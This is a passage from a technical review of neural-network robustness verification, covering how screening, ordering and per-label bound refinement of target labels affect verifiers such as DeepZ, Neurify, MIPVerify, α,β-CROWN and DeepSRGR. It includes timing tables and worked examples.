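| 3 | 100 | 2,246 | 10.3 | 0.22 | 213 | 212 |
| 5 | 100 | 2,362 | 10.5 | 0.22 | 220 | 219 |
| 7 | 100 | 2,501 | 10.4 | 109 | 21.0 | 18.6 |
| 9 | 98 | 2,984 | 10.4 | 177 | 15.9 | 11.8 |
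| 11 | 95 | 3,490 | 10.3 | 750 | 4.6 | 2.9 |
| 15 | 82 | 4,245 | 10.4 | 1,626 | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| 25 | 8 | 5,686 | 10.5 | 2,376 | 2.4 | 1.0 |

At ε = 5, screening took 10.5 seconds and DeepZ then ran for 0.22 seconds. That is probably fixed overhead, since DeepZ also took 0.21 to 0.23 seconds on two other convolutional networks, one of them eight times larger, when screening left little or nothing to verify. Screening, a faster incomplete method, had already proved all 100 images, leaving DeepZ essentially nothing to verify, so the factor of 218 measures how much faster screening was. Part of this advantage came from good engineering. Guo and colleagues stored the symbolic formulas as arrays of coefficients and turned each convolution into a matrix product, which a standard numerical library computes quickly on many cores.

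The last five printed rates do not follow from the printed times. They would if DeepZ alone had taken between about 2,210 and 2,430 seconds in each of those rows, instead of 2,501 to 5,686. The rates and times seem to come from different runs of the original tool. At ε = 25, the printed times imply that screening more than halved the running time, while the printed rate implies that it saved almost nothing. The smaller saving is easier to believe, because DeepZ could prove only 8 of the 100 images at that radius, so screening could hardly have removed more than half of the work. The discrepancy doesn't affect the headline figure.

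The baseline was also slower in the second paper. On the smallest network at ε = 1, DeepZ alone took 4.01 seconds in 2020 and 19.22 seconds in 2021, although both papers list the same processor and DeepZ proved the same 96 images. With target labels, the total time rose from 0.64 to 1.43 seconds. The speed-up therefore rose from 6 to 13 largely because DeepZ had become slower, so absolute times on one network are a better guide than the ratio.

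Guo and colleagues also tested DeepPoly, another incomplete tool. Screening improved it only a little on fully connected networks, where it was already fast. On the convolutional networks the gains were similar to those for DeepZ, and they were higher on the largest one because DeepPoly alone needed more time there. Neurify already discards labels that its bounds rule out, so Guo and colleagues attribute its gains of up to 4.55 times entirely to sorting.

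### Why the gain fades

If a verifier takes time T alone, screening takes s, and the verifier then needs T′ for the remaining labels, the speed-up is T/(s + T′), which cannot exceed T/s even when screening rules out every label. This limit was about 224 for the network with 5,704 ReLUs at ε = 5. For the largest network, with 48,064 ReLUs, it was only 12 to 14 for ε up to 9, because screening took about 105 seconds and DeepZ alone took 1,225 to 1,509 seconds. Screening left essentially nothing to verify in both cases, so the actual speed-ups were close to these limits.

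When screening rules out hardly any labels, T′ is close to T and the screening time s is wasted. This matters little for a slow verifier such as MIPVerify but can matter for a fast one. On the smallest network at ε = 7, Wan and colleagues measured 4.14 seconds for DeepZ alone and 4.74 seconds with target labels, an increase of about 15 per cent.

T′ grows with ε partly because more labels become reachable, and a sound test cannot rule out a reachable label. At ε = 11, 80 of the 99 images had an adversarial example for the smallest network. Ruling out the other labels for such an image saves less work than one might expect, because the procedure stops at the first counterexample.

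Loose bounds are the other cause, and they take effect earlier. At ε = 5, MIPVerify showed that 85 of the 99 images were still robust, but the saving had dropped to 34 per cent. In a wider box, relaxation errors compound until the score ranges overlap even for labels that no perturbation can reach.

Robust training can counteract both effects. The largest network in the 2021 experiments was trained with DiffAI, which uses such bounds during training. At ε = 35, DeepZ still proved robustness for 86 of the 95 images that the network classified correctly, and target labels made the run 7 times faster. On an ordinarily trained convolutional network with 3,604 ReLUs, DeepZ proved none of the 100 images robust at that radius, and target labels saved no time. Guo and colleagues list large perturbations and fragile networks as the two main threats to their approach.

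### Label elimination in MIPVerify

MIPVerify eliminated labels before either paper appeared. It uses the maximum of the wrong labels' scores, and a label cannot affect that maximum if its upper bound lies below another's lower bound. Tjeng and colleagues first bound the scores with interval arithmetic, remove the labels that this rules out, and compute tighter bounds with linear programming only for the rest. They present label elimination as one of the two main reasons their verifier can handle large networks.

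Wan and colleagues say their method is faster because MIPVerify treats all the wrong labels alike and looks for an adversarial example for every one of them. That is too simple, because this elimination step can rule some of them out. But the step does lack a comparison with the true label, since its maximum runs over the wrong labels only. A notebook in MIPVerify's documentation, *interpreting the output of find adversarial example*, describes the violation in the same way, as the highest score among the target labels reaching the highest score among the others.

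Suppose the true label scores between 10 and 12, and wrong labels A, B and C score in [0, 5], [1, 4] and [−3, 0.5]. The rule for the maximum eliminates C, because 0.5 is below B's lower bound of 1. It keeps A and B, since either could be the highest wrong label. The interval test rules out all three, because their upper bounds are below 10, the true label's lower bound. Comparing wrong labels only with one another always leaves at least one of them, so it can make the solver's problem smaller but cannot finish the proof. However, one sentence in the paper by Tjeng and colleagues refers to the lower bound of "some other output neuron", which could include the true label, so the description is not completely clear.

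Screening with symbolic intervals also runs before any of MIPVerify's work, so an image that it settles takes a few milliseconds. MIPVerify reaches the output scores only after computing bounds for the hidden units, often with linear programs. In the main timing test by Tjeng and colleagues, bounds took 3.44 of the 3.52 seconds per image and the final search took 0.08. In one documented run with nine target labels, MIPVerify spent 156 seconds on upper bounds and 107 on lower bounds, then reported a solving time of 278 seconds. That run looked for the closest adversarial example, which is the standard task of the function that MIPVerify's *Single Image* documents. This task is harder than deciding whether an adversarial example exists within a fixed ε.

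A fairer baseline would run the same symbolic bounds once on each image and call MIPVerify only if they fail to certify it. This baseline would treat target labels separately only when checking the nine results. Any further gain from screening labels would come from images where the bounds rule out some labels but not others. Neither paper reports this comparison, so the 36-fold gain at ε = 1 is evidence that a fast first pass helps, but much weaker evidence that working label by label does.

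Tjeng and colleagues also report how many labels their rule eliminates on average. They used one convolutional architecture and trained a separate network for each radius to do well under linear-programming bounds. The average fell from 6.57 labels at ε = 0.1 to 5.84 at 0.2, 4.57 at 0.3 and 2.67 at 0.4 (here on a scale from 0 to 1). For a network with the same architecture but trained on PGD attacks, the rule eliminated only 3.14 labels at ε = 0.1, although the network was about as robust as far as the verifier could establish. For a third network, trained with a different kind of bound, the rule eliminated no labels, although at least 69 per cent of the test images were robust. The number of labels a bound can eliminate therefore depends on whether training made that bound tight, as well as on how robust the network is.

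### Screening in α,β-CROWN

Recent verifiers include a fast first pass to screen labels. According to the documentation of MathWorks' *networkVerificationOptions*, part of its interface to α,β-CROWN, the verifier can first run CROWN, a linear bounding method by several of the researchers behind Fast-Lin. It can then run α-CROWN, which adjusts the relaxation to tighten the bounds, by default over 100 iterations. The SolverPruneAfterCrown option removes the labels that CROWN has already verified, so that α-CROWN works only on the others.

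Pruning can save a lot of computation when there are many labels. By default, α-CROWN handles at most 32 target labels at a time, a limit that depends on the graphics processor's memory. A classifier with 200 labels has 199 target labels, which fill seven batches. If the first pass leaves 20 of them, one batch is enough. For a digit classifier, all nine target labels fit into one batch from the start, so pruning saves less. Pruning is off by default.

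A first pass combined with an attack can settle many images. In a MathWorks example, α,β-CROWN checks 20 images of digits with pixel changes of up to 0.01, using PGD and a CROWN pass but no branch and bound. It proves 4 images robust, finds adversarial examples for 13 and leaves 3 undecided. The 13 images with adversarial examples each have at least one reachable label, which screening could never rule out.

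Screening labels one at a time matters most on images that the first pass cannot certify as a whole. The competition's TinyImageNet benchmark was filtered to contain only such images. A comparable first pass would leave at least one label unresolved on nearly every image there, but it may still rule out most of the 199 incorrect labels, which the verifier then need not check with branch and bound.

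## Ordering the labels that remain

After screening, the back-end verifier must check the labels that the bounds could not rule out. If one of them has an adversarial example, the run can end as soon as the verifier finds it, so the running time depends on which labels come first. Wan and colleagues sort the labels to start with the ones an adversary seems most likely to reach.

### The guided algorithm

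The procedure, published in 2020, computes the score ranges, drops the labels that the interval test rules out, and sorts the rest into a list. It then passes the labels to the back-end verifier in order, one at a time, and stops at the first adversarial example. If the verifier returns "unknown" for a label, the procedure sets a flag and moves on. If it reaches the end of the list, it returns "robust" only if the flag is not set.

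Guo and colleagues kept the same loop in 2021 and named it eager falsification. For their image of a 7, the list at ε = 5 is 3, 9, 2. If the verifier cannot decide label 3 but then finds an adversarial example for label 9, the loop returns "not robust" without checking label 2.

The loop continues after an "unknown" because a later label may still yield a counterexample. If the back end can only prove labels safe, the loop could stop at the first "unknown", because no later result can change the overall answer.

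The order in which labels are checked cannot change the answer of a complete back end with unlimited time, because whether a perturbation can reach a given label depends only on the network, the image and ε. If at least one label is reachable, the loop eventually finds one. If none is, the verifier proves this for every label. The order can still affect which adversarial example is returned. The same holds for an incomplete back end as long as its answer for one label never depends on its other calls, a condition that fails when the labels share a time limit.

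All this assumes that the program combines the answers correctly. Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, describe a verifier with a bug in this step. If the verifier found a counterexample for an earlier alternative in a property but none for the last, it lost the counterexample, so its answer depended on the order of the alternatives.

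### Three ways to rank labels

The simplest ranking orders the labels by their scores on the unperturbed image, starting with the runner-up, and needs only one run of the network. In the example from Guo and colleagues, the network gives the image a 72 per cent probability of being a 7, 15 per cent of being a 3 and 6 per cent of being a 9, so label 3 comes first and label 9 second.

Label affinity uses the score ranges instead. It is u_j − l_t, the target label's upper bound minus the true label's lower bound. Since l_t is the same for every target label, affinity gives the same ranking as the 2020 paper, which sorts by u_j alone.

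For the image of a 7, the two rules give these orders:

| ε | By affinity | The same labels by clean score |
|---|---|---|

| 5 | 3, 9, 2 | 3, 9, 2 |
| 7 | 9, 2, 3, 5, 0, 8, 1 | 3, 9, 2, 5, 8, 0, 1 |

The rules agree at ε = 5, but at ε = 7 affinity moves label 3 from first place to third and swaps labels 0 and 8. Guo and colleagues give this change as the reason to prefer affinity, because a clean score does not depend on ε. But they do not report which of these labels have adversarial examples at ε = 7, so the example does not show which rule is right.

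The order changes with ε because a label's upper bound is its clean score plus the rise that the bounds allow. Suppose the upper bound is 3 + 0.5ε for label 3 and 1.8 + 0.7ε for label 9. At ε = 5 the bounds are 5.5 and 5.3, so label 3 ranks first. At ε = 7 they are 6.5 and 6.7, so label 9 ranks first. As the box grows, the order depends less on the clean scores and more on how sensitive the scores are to the pixels. However, part of the rise may be relaxation error, which no adversary can exploit.

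Wan and colleagues' second argument against clean scores supports using symbolic intervals to screen labels, but it gives no reason to sort labels by those intervals. They expect intervals to produce a list closer to the real one because intervals never exclude a label that an adversary can reach. But a list of all nine labels sorted by clean score doesn't exclude any reachable label either.

A third rule sorts labels by the lower bound on the margin, smallest first. It can correct an error that the other two rules share. For example, three labels might have scores that depend only on one hidden unit h, which equals 5 on the unperturbed image and can take any value from 0 to 10. The true label scores h + 1, label A scores h, and label B always scores 3.

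| Label | Clean score | Affinity | Lowest margin | Reachable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 9 | 1 | no |
| B | 3 | 2 | −2 | yes, if h ≤ 2 |

Clean scores and affinity both put A first, although A's score is 1 below the true label's at every input. The margin rule eliminates A and puts B first. Neither paper tried this rule. Guo and colleagues suggest another measure for future work, the percentage by which two score ranges overlap.

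### Why affinity is not a probability

Both papers describe sorting labels by the probability of finding an adversarial example. For one image, one network and one ε, a label either has an adversarial example or doesn't, so the probability can only describe how often labels of some kind have one across many images, or how confident someone should be that a label has one before running the verifier.

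Affinity measures neither. It is a difference between two scores. In Guo and colleagues' small example network, the affinities are 23 and 7. Multiplying the last layer's weights and constants by 10 would change these values to 230 and 70 without changing any of the network's decisions. A large affinity can also come entirely from comparing scores at different inputs, as with label A above, which has an affinity of 9 but cannot be the network's output.

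Guo and colleagues partly concede the point, writing that the true probabilities are too hard to calculate and that only their order matters. Knowing their order would be enough if every label took the same time to check. If some take longer, the best order to check them in depends on how large the probabilities are, so affinity would first have to be calibrated. One could do this by running a complete verifier on many images and recording how often labels with a given affinity have adversarial examples.

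### The order with the least expected time

Suppose that checking label j takes c_j seconds and finds an adversarial example with probability p_j, independently of the results for the other labels. The verifier always spends c₁ on the first label. It spends c₂ only if the first label is safe, and c₃ only if the first two are. The expected time is

c₁ + (1 − p₁)c₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)c₃ + …

To find the best order, consider two neighbours on the list, i and j. Swapping them has no effect on the labels before them. It has no effect on the labels after them either, because the verifier gets that far only if both i and j are safe. The comparison therefore comes down to two expressions:

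- with i first, c_i + (1 − p_i)c_j
- with j first, c_j + (1 − p_j)c_i

Checking label i just before label j takes less expected time than the reverse order exactly when p_i c_j > p_j c_i, that is, when p_i/c_i > p_j/c_j. If a list is not in descending order of p/c, swapping some pair of neighbouring labels reduces the expected time. The best order is therefore descending p/c, the chance of ending the run per second of work.

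For example, suppose label A has an adversarial example with probability 0.6 and takes 100 seconds to check, while label B has one with probability 0.3 and takes 10 seconds. Starting with A takes 100 + 0.4 × 10 = 104 seconds on average, and starting with B takes 10 + 0.7 × 100 = 80 seconds. The ratios of probability to time are 0.006 for A and 0.03 for B. Ranking by probability alone would put A first and take 30 per cent longer on average.

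This is an old result about tests that take money or time, such as medical tests, where one positive test settles the question. *Approximation Algorithms for Stochastic Boolean Function Evaluation and Stochastic Submodular Set Cover* (2013) states the rule as testing in order of increasing c/p and calls it well known. *A General Framework for Approximating Min Sum Ordering Problems* (2020) says that people have rediscovered it many times, and that the fixed order is optimal even among strategies that choose each test based on earlier results.

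The time a verifier spends on a label usually depends on the outcome, since it may find a counterexample quickly but take much longer to complete a proof. The rule still holds if c_j is the average time over both outcomes.

Affinity does not estimate c_j, and it may even favour labels that take a long time to check. If a safe label has a high affinity, the bounds are far from proving it safe, so its proof will probably take longer than most. The number of unstable units predicted solving time well in the experiments of Tjeng and colleagues, but it cannot distinguish between the labels of an image because they all share the same hidden units.

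The independence assumption is also doubtful. *Sequential testing problem* (2025), a review of the field, notes that many studies make it. Target labels share an image and a network, so if one label is reachable, others probably are too. With two labels this makes no difference, because the expected time contains only the first label's probability. With three it can. Suppose each check takes 10 seconds and the labels behave like this:

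- A is reachable on 50 per cent of images.
- B is reachable on 40 per cent, and A is reachable on all of these as well.
- C is reachable on 30 per cent, and A is reachable on none of these.

The order A, B, C follows the rule and takes 10 + 5 + 5 = 20 seconds on average, because B is always safe when A is. The order A, C, B takes 10 + 5 + 2 = 17 seconds. *Cost-Optimal Decision Diagrams for Stochastic Boolean Function Evaluation* (2026) allows any probability distribution, including those where tests are dependent, and shows that building an optimal strategy for arbitrary formulas is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. For nine labels joined by an OR, estimating the probabilities and times is harder in practice than finding the best order.

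### When order can save time

On a robust image, the total time is the same in any order. If every remaining label is reachable, the first call ends the run, so the order affects only how long that call takes. Ordering helps most on images where one or two labels out of many are reachable.

If k of n remaining labels are reachable, the verifier reaches one of them on the first call with a perfect ranking, and on call number (n + 1)/(k + 1) on average with a random order. With nine labels remaining, a random order takes five calls on average if one label is reachable, so a perfect ranking would save four. If four are reachable, a random order takes two calls on average, and a perfect ranking would save only one. Screening reduces the possible gain further. For the image of a 7 at ε = 5, three labels remain, and if one of them is reachable, a random order takes two calls on average.

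Running an attack before the proof removes most of the images on which order matters. In the experiments of Tjeng and colleagues at ε = 0.1, PGD missed the counterexamples for only 27 of the 10,000 test images, so a well-chosen order could help only on those. On the network trained for ε = 0.4, it missed them for 976. Troxell and colleagues likewise describe non-robust problems as easier, because attacks often expose them quickly, and robust ones near the limit as the real test of a verifier.

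Checking labels in a good order can save time on a robust image if the task is to find the smallest ε at which the network fails. Suppose the closest adversarial example for label 3 is at ε = 5.2 and the closest for label 9 is at 6.0. If the verifier solves label 3 first, it then only has to show that label 9 has no adversarial example within 5.2. Starting with label 9 would require finding the example at 6.0 and then solving label 3 as well. Neither Wan and colleagues nor Guo and colleagues study this task.

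### Falsification rates by rank

Guo and colleagues tested whether labels with a higher affinity have adversarial examples more often. For each of six networks, they took 100 images, sorted each image's labels by affinity, and looked for an adversarial example for every label. The falsification rate at a given rank is the share of images with an adversarial example for the label at that rank, among the images on which the network is not robust. They used MIPVerify for two of the fully connected networks. For the other four networks, they used DeepPoly and counted only real counterexamples, so they may have missed some labels that have adversarial examples.

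In most cases, lower-ranked labels had adversarial examples less often, as expected if affinity is informative. The exception was the network with five hidden layers of 100 units at ε = 3, where the fourth label had adversarial examples more often than the first. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the symbolic intervals, which overestimate the score ranges and can raise a safe label's rank.

Many of these rates are based on very few images. The published verification results limit how many correctly classified images can be non-robust, because a sound verifier's proof of robustness rules an image out. The counts for the first network, and for the second at ε = 3 and 5, are exact. The others are upper limits from DeepZ's proofs.

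| Network | ε = 3 | ε = 5 | ε = 7 | ε = 9 | ε = 15 | ε = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 48 ReLUs | 6 | 14 | 46 | 62 | – | – |
| Fully connected, 200 ReLUs | 2 | 5 | ≤ 85 | – | – | – |
| Fully connected, 500 ReLUs | ≤ 18 | ≤ 66 | ≤ 96 | ≤ 99 | – | – |
| Convolutional, 3,604 ReLUs | ≤ 1 | ≤ 1 | ≤ 2 | ≤ 3 | ≤ 11 | ≤ 71 |
| Convolutional, 5,704 ReLUs | 0 | 0 | 0 | ≤ 2 | ≤ 18 | ≤ 92 |
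| Convolutional, 48,064 ReLUs | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | ≤ 1 | ≤ 3 |

When only one image is non-robust, every rate is either 0 or 100 per cent. The evidence for the convolutional networks therefore comes almost entirely from the largest perturbations, and the exception at ε = 3 involves at most 18 images. The most reliable evidence comes from the smallest network at ε = 7 and 9, which has 46 and 62 images and uses a complete verifier.

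Falling rates are also weaker evidence about running time than they seem. The loop checks the second label only when the first is safe, so the relevant figure is how often the second label is reachable on those images. If it is reachable only where the first one is too, it will never end a run, however high its overall rate. Ordering labels by their clean scores might well produce falling rates too, since a label that already scores highly needs a smaller increase to become the top label. Guo and colleagues did not plot that ordering for comparison.

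### Neurify with and without sorting

Neurify is the best candidate for measuring the effect of label order alone because it already screens labels itself. The guided version was at most 5.55 times as fast as the original (an acceleration rate of 4.55), and Guo and colleagues attribute the whole gain to sorting.

The timings that Wan and colleagues published a year earlier make this hard to accept. Each cell gives the total seconds for Neurify alone, then for the guided version, including sorting.

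| ε | Two layers of 24 | Two layers of 100 | Five layers of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 → 0.5 | 3.1 → 2.0 | 5.4 → 5.1 |
| 3 | 12.0 → 3.2 | 12.5 → 14.9 | 52.8 → 51.6 |
| 5 | 57.0 → 53.8 | 56.9 → 63.3 | 116.8 → 118.9 |
| 7 | 73.7 → 64.7 | 151.3 → 168.7 | 122.1 → 151.5 |
| 9 | 92.9 → 88.9 | 141.0 → 172.0 | 131.2 → 152.3 |
| 11 | 86.2 → 69.5 | 115.6 → 130.2 | 120.7 → 146.0 |

For the network with two layers of 100 units at ε = 1, MIPVerify proved that all 98 correctly classified images were robust, so the order of the labels could not have saved any time on them. Yet the guided version of Neurify took 36 per cent less time than the unmodified version. Unmodified Neurify also processed the two misclassified images, but these are unlikely to account for a third of the total. A better explanation is that the new code screens the labels before Neurify starts, and does so faster than Neurify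 would. Guo and colleagues say that Neurify's way of propagating symbolic intervals becomes inefficient as networks grow. Their largest gains for Neurify also came at small perturbations, where the fewest images have adversarial examples.

At larger perturbations, where ordering the labels could save more time, the 2020 results are poor. The guided version was slower in 9 of the 18 runs, and by more than 20 per cent in three of them. It was faster in every run on the smallest network, by 4 to 81 per cent. The two versions did not always settle the same images, so their times are not exactly comparable. But these runs don't show that sorting by affinity reliably saves time.

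Neither paper isolates the effect of ordering the labels. Both compare the guided tools with unmodified ones, so the screening, the splitting by label and the order all change together. Wan and colleagues also compare their method with a random choice of labels and with clean scores, but they don't time either alternative. A proper test would keep the screening and the back end fixed, vary only the order, and report the times for non-robust images with at least two labels left.

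*Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers* (2019) makes this kind of comparison for a different type of classifier, one that labels an input by the most similar training examples. It times the same algorithm with and without first sorting the examples from other classes. Sorting cut the average number of subproblems from 25.5 to 2.5 and the running time from 36.7 to 8.3 seconds. But the task there is to find minimum adversarial perturbations, where a good early answer can save work on every input, so the result is little evidence of how much sorting would help with nine target labels at a fixed ε.

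### Attacks and batches in later verifiers

Later tools mostly avoid choosing which label to try first. Some attack all the labels before attempting any proof. The verifier in *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) runs two versions of PGD towards every class, each with 5 restarts of 50 steps, so it searches for a reachable label just as thoroughly if that label ranks last. For a digit classifier with nine wrong labels, that is up to 4,500 steps, not counting some extra steps to vary the starting points.

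An attack can also select its target label as it runs. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) runs ten steps of PGD on the smallest margin over all the wrong labels. Each step targets the label with the smallest margin at the current input, so the target can change between steps. This ranks labels by actual scores inside the box instead of bounds, and takes almost no compute. The attack can still settle on one label and miss a reachable one that had a larger margin at the start.

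Graphics processors can also avoid the need to order labels, because they can bound many at once. According to MathWorks documentation, α,β-CROWN by default runs an attack with 64 restarts of 100 steps before it attempts a proof. It then handles all nine wrong labels of a digit classifier in one batch, so none comes first. A separate setting controls how many problems enter the branch-and-bound search together at the start, which for a classifier can be as many as there are labels. The documented options include several rules for choosing which unit to split, but none for ordering labels.

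The earlier calculation still matters when labels are checked in parallel. Suppose labels A and B, which take 100 and 10 seconds, run side by side on two processors. The run ends after 10 seconds with probability 0.3 and after 100 seconds otherwise, so it takes 73 seconds on average. Trying B first on one processor takes 80. The second processor therefore saves 7 seconds but raises total processor time from 80 to 83 seconds. For a classifier with hundreds of labels and a limited batch size, a good order could still help choose which batch to run first.

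The annual competition gives tool builders little reason to work on ordering labels. In 2025, a correct answer earned 10 points however long it took within the time limit, so finding a counterexample faster helped only if the tool would otherwise have run out of time (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025). The teams' descriptions of the six highest-placed tools mention no rule for ordering labels, though they are short and may leave out such details. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) cites the work of Wan and colleagues but puts all the wrong labels into one mixed-integer program with a maximum, so it has no need to order them.

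*Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) applies the idea of trying the likeliest failure first at a finer scale, to the cases within a branch-and-bound search. It ranks the cases by how likely each is to contain a counterexample, using the case's bound and its depth in the search. No published method appears to learn an order of target labels from data, although a verifier's logs would supply training examples, with the score bounds, time taken and result for each label.

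## Fitting bounds and refinement to one target label

The target label can change how a verifier computes its bounds, as well as which problems it solves and in what order. The lower line of an unstable ReLU may have any slope from 0 to 1, and the best slope for one target label can be the worst for another. A verifier can also assume that the target label scores higher than the true one, which often leaves only a small part of the box to consider. The resulting bounds are tighter, but they hold only for that label, so the verifier has to compute them again for the next one.

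### Two labels that need opposite slopes

Take a network with one input x, which is 0 before any change and may move between −1 and 1. It has two hidden units, h₁ = ReLU(x) and h₂ = ReLU(x + 2). Only h₁ is unstable, since h₂ always equals x + 2. The true label scores h₁ + ½, label A scores h₂ − 2, and label B always scores 0. The margins are therefore

m_A = h₁ − x + ½ and m_B = h₁ + ½.

Both margins have a true minimum of ½, so both labels are safe. To prove this, a verifier replaces h₁ with a linear lower bound s·x. A's margin is then at least (s − 1)x + ½, which is lowest at x = 1. B's margin is at least s·x + ½, which is lowest at x = −1.

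| Slope s | Lower bound for A | Lower bound for B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −½ | ½ |
| ½ | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | ½ | −½ |

Proving A safe requires a slope above ½ and proving B safe requires one below ½, so no single slope proves both. Fast-Lin, which uses parallel lines, has a slope of ½ here and proves neither. DeepPoly uses a slope of 0 or 1, whichever leaves the smaller area between the lines. The areas are equal for this unit, and either choice proves only one label safe. A verifier that chooses the slope separately for each label proves both safe without splitting any unit.

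The slope of the lower line directly affects the bound only where the verifier uses that line. If a last-layer unit has a negative weight in the margin, the verifier uses the upper line instead.

### Slope optimisation in α-CROWN

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, treat each slope as an adjustable parameter α. Their method, now known as α-CROWN, repeats three steps:

1. Compute a lower bound on the margin with the current slopes, working backwards as Fast-Lin does.
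2. Compute how a small change in each slope would affect this bound.
3. Move each slope in the direction that raises the bound, but keep it between 0 and 1.

Every slope in that range gives a sound bound, so the verifier can stop after any number of steps. In the example, a slope that starts at ½ moves up to 1 for label A and down to 0 for label B. If the verifier adjusted one slope for both labels to raise the sum of their bounds, it would make no progress, because that sum is 0 for every slope.

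A linear program has no slope to choose, because it includes both h₁ ≥ 0 and h₁ ≥ x. With the same hidden-unit bounds, the best slopes give exactly the same bound as linear programming. α-CROWN can give a tighter bound because it can also adjust the slopes used to compute the hidden-unit bounds, while a linear program takes those bounds as fixed. Xu and colleagues report a speed-up of about 30 times over basic branch and bound with linear programming, and of up to 3 times over the best complete verifiers of the time. Much of the speed-up comes from running on a graphics processor, so the figures don't isolate the effect of the slopes.

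Slopes that suit label A never make a bound false for label B. They can only make it loose.

### Split constraints in β-CROWN

After branch and bound splits a unit with input z, α-CROWN uses the correct linear piece in each half, but it still takes the minimum over the whole box, including inputs that the split excludes. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) corrects this with a multiplier β ≥ 0 for each split. In the half with z ≥ 0, the verifier subtracts β·z from the margin m_j. This can only lower the margin in that half, so the minimum of m_j − β·z over the whole box is a sound lower bound there. In the half with z ≤ 0, the verifier adds β·z instead. It then adjusts the multipliers together with the slopes.

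Suppose a verifier splits h₁ in the example. In the half where x ≥ 0, B's margin is x + ½. Its minimum over the whole box is −½, at x = −1, which lies outside this half. Subtracting β·x with β = 1 leaves the constant ½, which is the correct minimum for this half. A's margin here is the constant ½, so its best multiplier is 0. In the half where x ≤ 0, the best multiplier is 1 for A and 0 for B. The best multipliers therefore depend on the label as well.

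With one input, the verifier could halve the box. Wang and colleagues give an example with two inputs, x and y, between −1 and 1, where a split adds the constraint x − y ≥ 0. This cuts the box diagonally, but both inputs still cover their full ranges, so a smaller box can't represent the remaining region.

Some splits contradict one another, so no input satisfies them all. β-CROWN can detect this because its bound then grows without limit as the multipliers increase. The method of Xu and colleagues must call a linear-programming solver in these cases to remain complete.

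Wang and colleagues tested β-CROWN on three CIFAR-10 networks, with a one-hour limit and 100 problems per network, each naming one target label. With a closely related rule for choosing which unit to split, the average time fell from 695 seconds for the earlier method to 226 on one network, from 496 to 118 on another, and from 106 to 6 on the third. A robustness proof for one of these images would have to cover all nine incorrect labels.

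### Assuming that the target label wins

To prove that label j is safe, a verifier can assume the opposite, that some input x′ in the box satisfies m_j(x′) ≤ 0. Adding this inequality to the relaxed problem removes all the points where the true label beats label j. The remaining points often cover a narrower range of pixel values and hidden-unit inputs, which allows a tighter relaxation that may remove more points. If no points remain, the assumption was false and label j is safe. Any remaining points may be real adversarial examples or artifacts of the relaxation.

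The method needs a single label to work well. The assumption that some wrong label wins is an OR, which a linear program can't express directly. The program would have to use the smallest convex set that contains every case, and this set may exclude nothing. For example, margins of −10 for A and 20 for B violate robustness, and so do margins of 20 for A and −10 for B. Any convex set that contains both violations also contains the point halfway between them, where both margins are 5 and the true label wins.

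Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Neural Network Verification through Spurious Region Guided Refinement*, built a tool on this idea called DeepSRGR. It first runs DeepPoly and lists the labels that DeepPoly can't rule out. For each of these labels, it repeats the following steps, by default up to five times:

1. Combine DeepPoly's linear constraints with the inequality for a violation. If no point satisfies them all, the label is safe.
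2. Use linear programming to find the lowest and highest possible value of every pixel and of every unstable unit's input.
3. Treat a unit as stable if its new range no longer includes both signs.
4. Run DeepPoly again with the new ranges, and check whether it now rules out the label.

Their worked example has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, both between −1 and 1. The true label scores x₁ + x₂ + 2.5, and label A scores ReLU(z), where z = x₁ − x₂ lies in [−2, 2]. The upper line for the ReLU is ½z + 1, so the margin is at least

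½x₁ + 1.5x₂ + 1.5,

which has a minimum of −0.5. DeepPoly therefore can't rule out A.

If A wins at some input, this expression must be zero or less there. That is possible only if x₁ ≤ 0 and x₂ ≤ −2/3, which narrows the range of z from [−2, 2] to [−1/3, 1]. On this smaller box, the upper line becomes ¾z + ¼, and the margin is at least ¼x₁ + 1.75x₂ + 2.25. This bound has a minimum of 0.25, so A can't win there, and the verifier has already excluded a win outside the smaller box. This proves that the margin is positive throughout the original box, but not that it is at least 0.25 throughout, because the second calculation covers only the smaller box.

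Yang and colleagues also describe a stricter assumption. The true label has the highest score on the unperturbed input and the scores change continuously, so if label A scores higher than the true label anywhere in the box, the two must tie somewhere in it. The verifier can therefore assume m_A = 0 instead of m_A ≤ 0, which leaves fewer points to consider.

DeepSRGR starts with the labels that look easiest to rule out, the reverse of the order that Wan and colleagues use. It can't find counterexamples, so it gains nothing from first trying the label most likely to yield one. Starting with easy labels helps because, once the tool has proved that label A never beats the true label, it can add that fact as a constraint when it examines label B.

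### Replacing the linear programs

DeepSRGR needed 29 rounds in total to rule out nine labels for one image on a network with nine layers of 200 units. With two linear programs per round for each of the 784 pixels and each of the 987 units that were unstable at the start, that could mean about 100,000 linear programs for a single image.

Kotha, Brix and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages*, introduced INVPROP, which uses the same assumption without a linear-programming solver. If m_j ≤ 0 and γ ≥ 0, then γ·m_j ≤ 0, so every violating input satisfies

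z ≥ z + γ·m_j.

A lower bound on the right-hand side over the whole box is therefore a lower bound on z for all violating inputs. The verifier computes this bound by ordinary bound propagation and adjusts γ to raise it. In the worked example, γ = 0 gives the original lower bound of −2 for z, and γ = 2/3 gives −1/3, the same bound that the linear program gives.

Ordinary bounds for a layer depend only on earlier layers, but INVPROP's bounds also depend on later ones because the assumption concerns the output. INVPROP therefore has to sweep through the layers repeatedly. The computation it needs grows with the square of the network's depth, compared with linear growth for ordinary bound propagation. Users can limit this by applying INVPROP only to the last few layers.

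The table shows how many of 50 digit images each tool proved robust, with the average time in brackets. The DeepPoly and DeepSRGR results come from Yang and colleagues, and the others from Kotha and colleagues, who allowed up to five minutes per image.

| Hidden layers × units | DeepPoly | DeepSRGR | α,β-CROWN | α,β-CROWN with INVPROP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
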